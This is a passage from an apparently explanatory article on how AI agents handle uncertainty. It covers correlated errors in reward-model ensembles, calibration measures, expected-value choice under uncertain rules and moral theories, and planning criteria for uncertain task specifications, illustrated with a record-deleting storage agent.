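Adding models makes this overconfidence worse. The true variance never falls below ρσ², here 0.6, while the estimate that assumes independence goes to zero.

Most reward-model ensembles use the standard deviation across members as the uncertainty of the mean, without dividing the variance by J. In this example, that gives a variance of 0.4, which is still too low, but by much less. When errors are nearly independent, this method overstates the variance: at ρ = 0 it gives 1 when the true value is 0.2. For five models, the estimate is correct at ρ = 4/9.

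The effect on credences can be large. Suppose five models score the advantage of deleting the old records over leaving them, and their mean score is +1.36. Rule F is true if the real advantage is negative. With normally distributed errors and no other information, the warranted credence in F is 5%. An agent that uses the spread across the models as its uncertainty about the mean gets 1.6%, close to the overconfident agent's 1%. An agent that assumes the models' errors are independent gets less than one in a million. If the errors really were independent and the mean were 0.74, the warranted credence would again be 5%, but using the spread would give 23%, close to the underconfident agent's 20%. An agent can't tell which of these mistakes it is making unless it knows ρ.

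### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

In the same August 2026 paper, Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared part of the error. For any function h of the responses that averages zero, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. Anything calculated from the scores therefore stays the same too.

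For example, all five models may score deletion highly because it is harmless, or because none of the people who judged the training examples knew about the company's retention rules. The scores and the disagreement can be identical in both cases. Assuming some structure for the errors can help distinguish the two, but the result then depends on that assumption.

The other solution is an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. A single noisy anchor is not enough, because its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the models share. Suppose the anchor's error has a variance of 0.5 and is independent of the models' errors. Subtracting the anchor from all five scores adds the same noise to each, so the variance of the mean appears to be 0.68 + 0.5 = 1.18, while disagreement stays at 0.32.

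Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. The covariance between the ensemble's error relative to one anchor and its error relative to the other gives the correct 0.68, because the noise terms cancel on average. In simulations where the true value was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of it at every level of anchor noise.

The anchors need to be independent of the reward models as well as of each other. Suppose both anchors are language models that share the ensemble's error and add some noise of their own. The shared error then cancels as well, and the method returns 0.08, the same wrong answer as assuming independence. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge.

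This is feasible for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but much harder for open-ended requests. When Afrin and Shihab compared two anchor models from different families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also calculate that certifying a useful upper limit on the ensemble's error variance would need about 100,000 pairs of answers. When they tried with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was useless.

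### How much error models share

The *effective number* of models, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), summarizes correlation as the number of independent models that would give an equally accurate mean. For the five models above, it is 1.5. Afrin and Shihab estimated it for four real reward models built on three families of language model, and got 1.49 and 1.56 for responses from two generators. If the models are equally accurate, that implies a ρ between 0.52 and 0.56. These estimates used a single anchor, so some of the apparent correlation may come from the anchor's noise.

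In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar lack of independence among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were prompted to act as judges and had no special training as reward models. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which the evaluator picks the better of two responses, the average correlation between their errors was 0.44, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

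Agreement between such judges is weak evidence that they are right. In another of Kohli's tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Many of the items were ambiguous, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

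Reward models can share errors because they start from the same pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. They then used each reward model to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already had the same leanings.

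In one training run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then held steady. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from a third base, Qwen. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found, in a test on 977 prompts, that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. If all the members of an ensemble are built on one base, they share leanings like these, so the leanings do not appear as disagreement. Mixing bases would expose some of them, though Kohli's results suggest that a good deal of shared error would remain.

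### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving tested this directly in 2022, using small language models from DeepMind and a dataset of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was of little use for deciding which comparisons to collect. A model trained on 4,096 examples selected by disagreement was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

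To find out why, they trained a reference model on all the human data and generated labels from its predictions, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. They then compared how much the ensemble's members disagreed with how wrong the ensemble was. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which they describe as explaining about 13% of the variance. Resampling the training data made no significant difference. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They note that staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from little data but also keeps the ensemble from varying.

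A correlation of 0.36 is less damning than it looks, however. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error, and individual errors vary around it. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of language models with implicit reward functions, includes a calculation of the correlation to expect from perfect calibration. It assumes that each squared error equals the predicted variance times the square of a standard normal variable. The ordinary correlation between squared error and predicted variance is then

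1 / √(3 + 2/k²),

where k is the standard deviation of the predicted variances divided by their mean. This is 0.45 when k is 1 and can never exceed 0.58. Gleave and Irving used a rank correlation and a different measure of error, so the ceiling doesn't apply to their figure directly, but the same randomness lowers it. The failure to beat random selection is separate evidence that the disagreement was uninformative, although they note that random selection may simply be hard to beat on a task this narrow.

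### Comparing the methods

Yang and colleagues made a broader comparison in February 2026. They trained the head ensemble, the LoRA ensemble, the dropout model and the Bayesian last layer on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 preference comparisons each, and tested them on RewardBench. The base models were generic Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

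Each method gives a score and an uncertainty u, which are used to construct an interval. For the ensembles, the interval is the score plus or minus 2u. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and a u of 0.2 for each, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident. With a u of 0.3 for each, the intervals overlap, so it is not. The *confident-false rate* is the share of all comparisons in which the prediction is confident but people preferred the response with the lower score.

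The other new measure, the *expected bound calibration error*, tests the intervals themselves. The lowest plausible probability that people prefer the first response (the lower bound) comes from the bottom of that response's interval and the top of the other's, and the highest (the upper bound) comes from the opposite ends. Predictions are sorted into bins by their lower bound, and the measure averages how far the bound exceeds the frequency with which people actually chose the first response. If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.70 and people chose the first response 65% of the time, the bin contributes 0.05, but if they chose it 90% of the time, the bin contributes nothing. Upper bounds give the same result, because swapping the two responses turns a lower bound into an upper bound.

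A model can therefore get a perfect score by always giving bounds of 0 and 1. To avoid rewarding this, Yang and colleagues rank models by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident false ones. But a model can offset more confident mistakes with more confident successes, which is a poor trade when one mistake does 100 units of harm and one success does 10 units of good.

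Calibration was fairly good, with expected calibration error generally below 0.10 and bound calibration error below 0.04. The main exception was the head ensemble on the largest generic model (32 billion parameters), where the bound error rose sharply. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on one of the three datasets.

Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen were much more accurate, and much more often confidently right, when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from generic models, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which adjust the language model. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the ranking score improved less and less with size, which Yang and colleagues attribute to greater overconfidence. As size increased,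 the rate of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose.

These figures are averages over a fixed set of responses, so they can be good even if there are serious errors on unusual responses. A robotics experiment shows how disagreement can fail as a measure of error when conditions change. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a simulated block would move when pushed. All three used the same frozen image model, much as several heads share one language model. For single steps under familiar conditions, disagreement correlated reasonably well with the physical error (0.56). When they made the floor slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement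 more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak concluded that the failure occurred because none of the three networks used information about how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so none could detect the change. They doubt that a more varied ensemble of the same kind would help. The gap between the predicted and observed next image did double on the slippery floor, but a robot can measure that gap only after it has acted.

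## Choosing the highest expected value

An agent needs a criterion for turning its credences into a choice, whether they come from demonstrations or from an ensemble of reward models. The standard one is expected value, under which the agent chooses the action with the highest average payoff, weighted by credence.

Suppose the storage agent can only delete the old records or leave them. If its credence in rule F is q, it expects deleting to earn

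10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

while leaving always earns 0. These are equal when q is 1/11, about 9.1%. The agent deletes the records if its credence is below this *switching point* and leaves them if it is above.

| Agent | Credence in F | What it expects from deleting | Choice | What it earns on average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1% | 8.9 | Delete | 4.5 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 5% | 4.5 | Delete | 4.5 | 0 |
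| Underconfident | 20% | −12 | Leave | 0 | 4.5 |

The overconfident agent expects deleting to earn almost twice what it really does, but it makes the same choice as the calibrated agent, so its error doesn't reduce what it earns. Both break rule F in 50 of 1,000 jobs. The underconfident agent never breaks it and loses 4.5 per job.

An error matters only if it moves the credence across the switching point, and how far across makes no difference. If the evidence warranted a credence of 5% in F, an agent would lose 4.5 per job whether it settled on 10% or 99%. The loss from such an error is 110 × |p − 1/11|, so it depends on how far the warranted credence p is from the switching point. If the evidence warranted 9%, an agent that settled on 10% would still make the wrong choice, but it would lose only 0.1 per job.

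In general, if an action gains G when it is allowed and loses L when it is forbidden, the switching point is a probability of G/(G + L) that it is forbidden. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet without one. She should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

### Which error costs less

It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that overconfidence is the safer error. Suppose the agent can also compress the records, which frees most of the space, breaks neither rule and earns 6. Deleting is now best only if 10 − 110q is more than 6, so the switching point falls to 3.6%. The calibrated agent compresses the records, and so does the underconfident one. The overconfident agent deletes them and loses 1.5 per job. (An option to ask a person moves the switching point again.)

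Changing the stakes has a similar effect. The next table uses the choice between deleting and leaving again, and varies the harm that deleting does when F is true.

| Harm if F is true | Switching point | Best choice at 5% | Loss from overconfidence | Loss from underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | Delete | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 17% | Delete | 0 | 7 |
| 100 | 9.1% | Delete | 0 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 2.4% | Leave | 10.5 | 0 |
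| 900 | 1.1% | Leave | 35.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | Leave | 0 | 0 |

The underconfident agent can never lose more than deleting would have earned. The overconfident agent's loss grows with the harm until even a credence of 1% is enough to stop it, which happens at a harm of 990. An agent with credence q deletes only if the harm is at most G(1 − q)/q. Putting that value into the expected payoff shows that the loss, in either direction, is at most

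G · |p − q| / q.

The limit is 40 for the overconfident agent and 7.5 for the underconfident one. Because the agent's credence in the dangerous rule, q, is in the denominator, the limit rises steeply as q approaches zero. It is 490 for a credence of 0.1% and about 500,000 for a credence of one in a million. An agent that treated the errors of five similar reward models as independent gave F even less credence than that. If F is missing from the agent's support, there is no limit. The expected-value criterion tolerates moderate overconfidence fairly well, but it gives no protection against a dangerous rule that the agent considers almost impossible.

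### A limit that holds for any set of actions

A similar limit applies to any number of actions and specifications. Let a be the action that looks best under the agent's credences q, and a* the one that is best under the warranted credences p. Write dᵢ for the payoff of a* minus the payoff of a if specification i is true. The loss is then Σ pᵢdᵢ. Since the agent chose a, it expected at least as much from a as from a*, so Σ qᵢdᵢ is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot lower the total. If all payoffs lie within a range U, no dᵢ can be larger than U in either direction. Therefore

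loss = Σ pᵢdᵢ ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)dᵢ ≤ U · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the original records case, payoffs run from −100 to +10, so U is 110. The overconfident agent is off by 0.04 on each rule, which limits its loss to 110 × 0.08 = 8.8. The underconfident agent is off by 0.15 on each, which limits its loss to 110 × 0.30 = 33. Their actual losses are much lower, at 0 and 4.5, because the limits hold even for the least favourable payoffs within the range.

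Some cases reach the limit. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, a predictor always gives a 50% chance to an event that happens slightly more often, say 51% of the time. Someone who trusts the predictor and earns 1 for each correct guess expects to earn the same from either guess. If she always guesses that the event will not happen, she earns 0.49 on average instead of the 0.51 she could have earned. The loss of 0.02 equals the sum of the errors in the two probabilities, which are 0.01 each.

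The loss from a given error grows with the stakes because it is multiplied by U. If every payoff in the records case were ten times larger, the underconfident agent would lose 45 per job, but the switching point would stay at 9.1% and the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) would still be 0.15.

### Calibration decision loss

Gopalan and Hu prove that, whatever the payoffs, someone who has only calibrated predictions to go on cannot do better than to treat them as true probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this is useful when decision makers weigh errors differently from the people who trained the model, since each decision maker can combine the same probabilities with their own view of how bad each error is.

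Hu and Wu turn this idea into a measure of miscalibration. For a single decision problem, they compare the payoff a person gets by trusting the predictions with the payoff she would get if she replaced each prediction with the event's actual frequency among the cases that received it. The difference is her loss from miscalibration. The *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

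In the paper's umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.2 when the forecast is 0.4, and 0.8 when the forecast is 0.6. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 0.5 loses nothing from these errors. The forecaster's CDL is still above zero because people with other thresholds can lose. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.6, so carrying one is better when the chance of rain is above 0.375. A person with these losses carries an umbrella when the forecast is 0.4, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Her average loss would be only 0.2 if she left it at home. The error therefore adds a loss of 0.28 on half of all days, or 0.14 per day on average.

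Hu and Wu prove that for events with two outcomes

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2·ECE.

The upper limit follows from the derivation above. With two outcomes, an error of |p − q| in one probability means an equal error in the other, and U is 1. The lower limit comes from a decision problem in which a forecaster earns 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The loss from miscalibration is then the average of (p − q)², which can't be less than ECE².

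Where a predictor falls between these limits depends largely on how varied its predictions are. If an agent sees the same evidence in every job, as the storage agent does, one badly placed switching point can make all of its choices wrong. Gopalan and Hu describe the opposite case, a predictor whose outputs are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and always too high by a small amount ε. Any switching point falls between the prediction and the truth in only about a fraction ε of cases, and the average loss over those cases is at most about ε. The CDL is therefore close to ε², although the ECE is ε.

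Rescaling all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 makes predictors easy to compare, but it hides the asymmetry in the table of harms. The overconfident agent's worst loss, 40, occurs when payoffs span 1,000, so it becomes 0.04. The underconfident agent's worst loss, 7.5, occurs when payoffs span 50, so it becomes 0.15. Rescaling therefore makes the underconfident agent look worse, while a developer who cares about the absolute size of a loss would rank the overconfident agent as worse.

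Predictions that are very close to calibrated can also lead to terrible decisions. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the rest. It never rains after the higher forecast and always rains after the lower one. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will have it on every dry day and no rainy ones.

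The storage agent could fail in the same way. Suppose F is true in one job out of 11, and the agent gives F a credence of 9.0% in those jobs and 9.2% in all the others. It then deletes only the records it should have kept, and loses an average of 9.1 per job compared with deleting nothing. ECE is high in both cases, but the distance from the predictions to the nearest calibrated set would be close to zero.

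With more than two specifications, the choice depends on all the credences, so there is no longer a single switching point. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 85% in a rule that permits deletion, 12% in one that forbids it, and 3% in one under which it makes no difference. Deleting gains 10 under the first rule and loses 100 under the second, so its expected value is 8.5 − 12 = −3.5, and the agent should leave the records. An agent that swaps the two smaller credences calculates 8.5 − 3 = 5.5 and deletes. It loses 3.5 per job on average, even though its credence in the most likely rule is correct.

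The limit U · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| still holds in such cases, and Hu and Wu show how to compute the CDL efficiently for any number of outcomes. Getting the credences right is harder. Hullman and colleagues note that methods for calibrating probabilities within each of many overlapping groups of cases need an impractical amount of data once there are more than a few possible answers.

### When the candidates are ethical theories

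An agent may also be unsure which ethical theory to follow, which philosophers call *moral uncertainty*. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a form of the expected-value criterion called maximising expected choiceworthiness. The *choiceworthiness* of an option under a theory is the strength of the moral reason to choose it if that theory is true.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the view with a person who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. She has illustrative credences of one third in Kantian ethics, which forbids lying, and two thirds in utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most happiness.

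| Option | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

She should tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is twice as likely to be right. She should lie only if her credence in Kantian ethics falls below 1/111, or about 0.9%. Lowering her credence from 33% to 3% therefore doesn't change what she should do, but lowering it from 1.5% to 0.5% does.

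As the stakes under one theory rise, the switching point falls, and the choice depends on the agent's smallest credences, which are the hardest to check. A storage agent would need thousands of jobs to check a credence of 0.1%, and for ethical theories there is no record of which ones turned out to be true.

Always choosing the option with the highest expected value can lead to what philosophers call *fanaticism*, in which tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine the choice. In the standard example, a mugger promises someone an astronomical reward in exchange for her wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has positive expected value even if she thinks he is almost certainly lying. Similarly, a moral theory that an agent considers very unlikely can determine its choice if the stakes are high enough under that theory. And if one theory makes an option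 infinitely good while another makes it infinitely bad, the option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is also a problem for ordinary decisions under uncertainty, and that the best solution there will probably work for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts that it will carry over. A common proposal for ordinary decisions is to limit how much any outcome can matter to a person, but some moral theories have no such limit. Under one such theory, each additional happy person improves the world by the same amount, however many there already are. That theory can still dominate the decisions of an agent with any credence in it. Baker argues that neither risk aversion nor ignoring theories the agent knows to be false solves the problem in any straightforward way.

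A software designer, unlike Baker's moral agent, can cap the payoffs in the code. By Baker's reasoning, though, a cap replaces the theory with unlimited payoffs with a different theory and gives the original no credence. Capping the payoffs may be a reasonable engineering choice, but it is also a judgement about ethics.

### The need for a common scale

Averaging also requires all the theories to measure payoffs in the same units. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that if one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

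An error of scale has exactly the same effect on an agent's choices as an error in credence, because multiplying the payoffs under a specification is equivalent to multiplying the odds on it by the same factor. The underconfident storage agent's odds on F are 4.75 times too high. An agent that had the warranted credence of 5% but put the harm at 475 instead of 100 would make the same choices, so nobody could tell from the choices alone which mistake an agent was making.

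For the storage agent, the company can fix the scale by deciding how many files' worth of free space would make up for one lost record. This is less straightforward for learned reward functions. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, doubling the assumed rationality coefficient b halves the inferred difference in value between two actions, so reward functions inferred with different values of b are on different scales.

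MacAskill and colleagues propose that many ethical theories share a universal scale of choiceworthiness. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) objects that theories do not usually come with an exchange rate between their units of value, and that any rate looks arbitrary. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If one unit of total well-being is worth the same as one unit of average well-being, the average theory has almost no influence on most choices, because a single action hardly changes the average.

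### Voting between theories

Voting methods need no exchange rate because each theory's influence depends on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. This also limits how much high-stakes theories can dominate. Ecoffet and Lehman built two such methods for agents that learn by trial and error. They assume that the designer sets the credences, perhaps by surveying the people affected.

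*Nash voting* trains a separate learner to represent each theory. Every learner starts with the same budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any action at any step. The system multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

*Variance voting* calculates the votes instead of letting the learners choose them. It takes the value of each action under each theory, divides it by that theory's standard deviation across actions, and averages the results, weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues also favour this kind of normalisation for theories with no common scale.

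Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. Their deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. As X grows, a smaller credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify diverting the trolley.

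Under Nash voting, by contrast, the theory with more credence always won, whatever the value of X, because both learners spent their whole budget on the single decision. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, and did not know how serious the second would be, the learners saved some votes if the first was minor, so the stakes affected the outcome. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome in every version.

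A second experiment added a compromise. The payoffs were as follows.

| Action | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is 5 and the two theories have equal credence, a plain average gives −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −2.5 for doing nothing, so diverting is the best option. Variance voting also chose to divert the trolley when the credences were similar. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert, because the learner with more credence could always secure its preferred action. Nash voting did occasionally compromise when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the learners without telling them which theory they were competing against.

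Variance voting has a different weakness, which is that adding an option can change how the agent chooses between the others. In a third experiment, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that ranks last under both theories (−300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one). The agent never chose it, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

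For example, suppose there is one bystander and five people on the main track. Diverting the trolley is better by 4 under the utilitarian theory and worse by 1 under the deontological one. If the method normalises over those two actions alone, the two theories' preferences are equally strong, and the agent diverts if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2 to 140 and the deontological one from 0.5 to 4.5, which raises the threshold to 89%. Under a plain average, the threshold would be 20% with or without doomsday.

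The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman trace the trade-off to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that no deterministic voting method can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one theory always decides the outcome.

In the records case, if the storage agent normalises over deleting and leaving alone, the choice works like a vote. The two rules have equally strong preferences, so the switching point is a credence of 50% in F. Agents with credences of 1%, 5% and 20% all delete, so underconfidence no longer makes the outcome worse. But if the warranted credence were 20%, deleting would lose 12 per job, and the agents would still delete if the harm were a million. Baker argues that normalisation avoids fanaticism only by ignoring the stakes, and that this is unacceptable.

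Ecoffet and Lehman's version avoids this by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent meets. Suppose deleting always gains 10 if P is true. If F is true, it does harm of 100 in one job out of 100 and harm of 1 in the rest. The switching point for the serious jobs is then 9.1%, the same as for a plain average. But if one job in ten is serious, the switching point rises to 24%. The agent becomes more willing to delete as its work becomes more dangerous, because the method gives the same harm under F less weight when serious harms are common.

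### My favourite theory

Another way to avoid exchange rates is to act on the theory with the most credence, a view known as *My Favourite Theory*. It applies the most-likely criterion to ethics. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this view leads to consistent choices over time, and that its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories or lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

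The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores the stakes. Suppose an agent has a credence of 60% in theory A and 40% in theory B. One option is worth 5 under A and 1 under B, and the other is worth 4 under both. An agent following My Favourite Theory picks the first option, which is better by 1 if A is true but worse by 3 if B is true. An agent maximizing expected value picks the second, which has an expected value of 4 rather than 3.4. Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that the objection assumes a unit of value under A can be compared with a unit under B, which they deny.

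Gustafsson, who once defended the view, has since found an objection that does not need this comparison. An agent starts with equal credence in A and B and is about to read an argument that will raise one of them to 60%. It will then face the choice just described, with the two theories swapped if the argument favours B. Under My Favourite Theory, it should take the risky option in both cases.

If A is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument favours A, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to A. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 according to B. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 according to both. The agent therefore follows a plan that is worse under every theory it considers possible, and it can work this out in advance.

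Variance voting makes the same choices if it normalises over the options available at the time. So does the *Borda rule*, which scores options only by their rank under each theory. Both can avoid this by normalising over every plan available at the start, but then the right choice depends on options the agent can no longer reach, which Gustafsson finds implausible. Ecoffet and Lehman's average over situations has a similar feature, since the decision about one set of records depends on how serious the agent's other jobs are. Gustafsson concludes that any method that doesn't compare stakes across theories has one of these two problems.

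## Following only the most probable rules

My Favourite Theory avoids comparing stakes by acting on a single theory. Engineers also often plan for a single rule, because this takes much less computation than planning for many. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *SCP-NL2TL* that most programs that translate instructions into formal rules for robots return only the most likely translation. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) compared this shortcut with three alternatives, using the table-setting robot mentioned at the start.

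### Rules about the order of events

Shah, Li and Shah write each candidate rule as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for describing sequences of events. A formula contains statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the bowl is in place". Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when the statements must hold. For example, "not bowl until plate" means the bowl must stay off the table until the plate is on it. Each run of the task either satisfies a formula or violates it.

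The credences come from a method that Shah, Kamath and colleagues published in 2018 in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Its formulas are built from three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold (the person's wrists stay clear of the centrepiece), steps that must eventually happen, and pairs of steps that must happen in a fixed order. A sampling program draws 10,000 formulas, and each formula's credence is roughly its share of the draws.

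The method favours specific formulas over vague ones. Each extra clause doubles a formula's likelihood for every demonstration that satisfies it, so a habit can easily look like a rule. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) gives an example from 71 table settings. People placed the fork before the spoon in all but four of them, and under one choice of prior the most probable formula required that order. This error is harmless because a robot that always places the fork first still sets the table correctly, but a formula that leaves out a real requirement is more dangerous.

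### Four ways to score a run

Let s be +1 if a run satisfies a formula and −1 if the run violates it, and let p be the agent's credence in the formula. Shah, Li and Shah define four rewards.

| Criterion | Reward for a run |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s for the most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s over every formula in the support |
| "Minimum regret" | Σ p·s over every formula in the support |
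| Chance-constrained | Σ p·s over the kept formulas |

The paper's "minimum regret" is the expected-value criterion applied to rule satisfaction, not minimax regret. Its value is twice the credence that the run is acceptable, minus 1. *Expected satisfaction* is a clearer name for it.

In one of the paper's simulations, an agent moves between the corners of a small map. All three candidate rules forbid the same corner, and each requires a visit to a different one of the other three. The agent's credences in the rules are 40%, 35% and 25%. Under the most-likely criterion, it reliably visits only the corner required by the 40% rule. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained agent needs rules with a combined credence of at least 70%. The first two total 75%, so it drops the third and reliably visits two corners. Under expected satisfaction or maximum coverage, the agent visits all three corners and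 so satisfies the true rule, whichever it is.

The last two criteria lead to different choices when rules conflict. In another simulation, two rules with credences of 5% and 15% forbid a visit to a corner, and a third, with a credence of 80%, requires it. An agent using maximum coverage avoids the corner because that satisfies more rules, while an agent using expected satisfaction follows the third rule and visits it.

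Shah, Li and Shah recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and expected satisfaction when the agent has inferred them from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria to save computation when the agent assigns most of its credence to a few formulas.

### Wrong credences under each criterion

Scoring every formula as +1 or −1 gives all rules the same stakes. If one rule required the storage agent to delete the old records and the other forbade it, the agent would maximize expected satisfaction by following the more probable rule. The next table therefore replaces +1 and −1 with the payoffs from the records case, where the agent can delete the records or leave them.

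| Criterion | Deletes if its credence in F is | Overconfident (1%) | Calibrated (5%) | Underconfident (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | below 9.1% | Delete | Delete | Leave |
| Most likely | below 50% | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 10% | 10% or less | Delete | Delete | Leave |
| Maximum coverage | zero | Leave | Leave | Leave |

Under the most-likely criterion, an error has no effect as long as the same rule remains the most probable. Simple overconfidence and underconfidence therefore have no effect, since they sharpen or flatten the credences without changing their order. A wrong rationality coefficient b also has no effect in the clerk example, because P is the most probable rule whenever the clerk deletes more files than she keeps.

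The drawback of this stability is that the agent ignores most of the information in its credences. A perfectly calibrated agent with a credence of 40% in F still deletes the records and loses an average of 34 per job. An error that changes the order also changes the agent's behaviour completely. For example, raising the credence in F from 49% to 51% takes the agent from always deleting the records to never deleting them.

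The chance-constrained criterion has a similar jump at the edge of the kept set. With δ = 10%, the agent drops F when its credence in F is 10% or less, and then behaves as if F were impossible. In the records case, this threshold is close to the expected-value switching point of 9.1% only because of the payoffs. If the harm were 900 instead of 100, a calibrated agent would still drop F, and it would lose 35.5 per job by deleting.

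A smaller δ helps only if the agent's credences are good. Suppose the harm is 2,000 and the designer sets δ to 1%. The calibrated agent keeps F and leaves the records. The overconfident agent drops F because its credence in F is exactly 1%, so it deletes the records and loses 90.5 per job. Under the expected-value criterion, the same agent would have left the records, since a 1% credence in F is enough to rule out deletion when the harm is that large. Once the agent drops a rule, the size of the harm under that rule no longer affects its choice, so the limit on losses from the previous section doesn't apply.

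Shah, Li and Shah describe δ as the maximum probability of failure, which is correct if the credences are calibrated and the agent can satisfy all the rules it keeps at once. If it keeps two conflicting rules with credences of 55% and 40%, it has to break one of them, so the probability of failure is at least 40%, even if δ is 10%.

Maximum coverage considers only which formulas have nonzero credence, not how large each credence is. In the records case it adds 10 and −100, so the agent leaves the records even if its credence in F is one in a million. This protects the agent from every error except a wrong list of candidates, but the list can depend partly on chance. A formula with a credence of 0.01% has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 independent samples, and it is given the same weight as every other formula if it appears and ignored otherwise.

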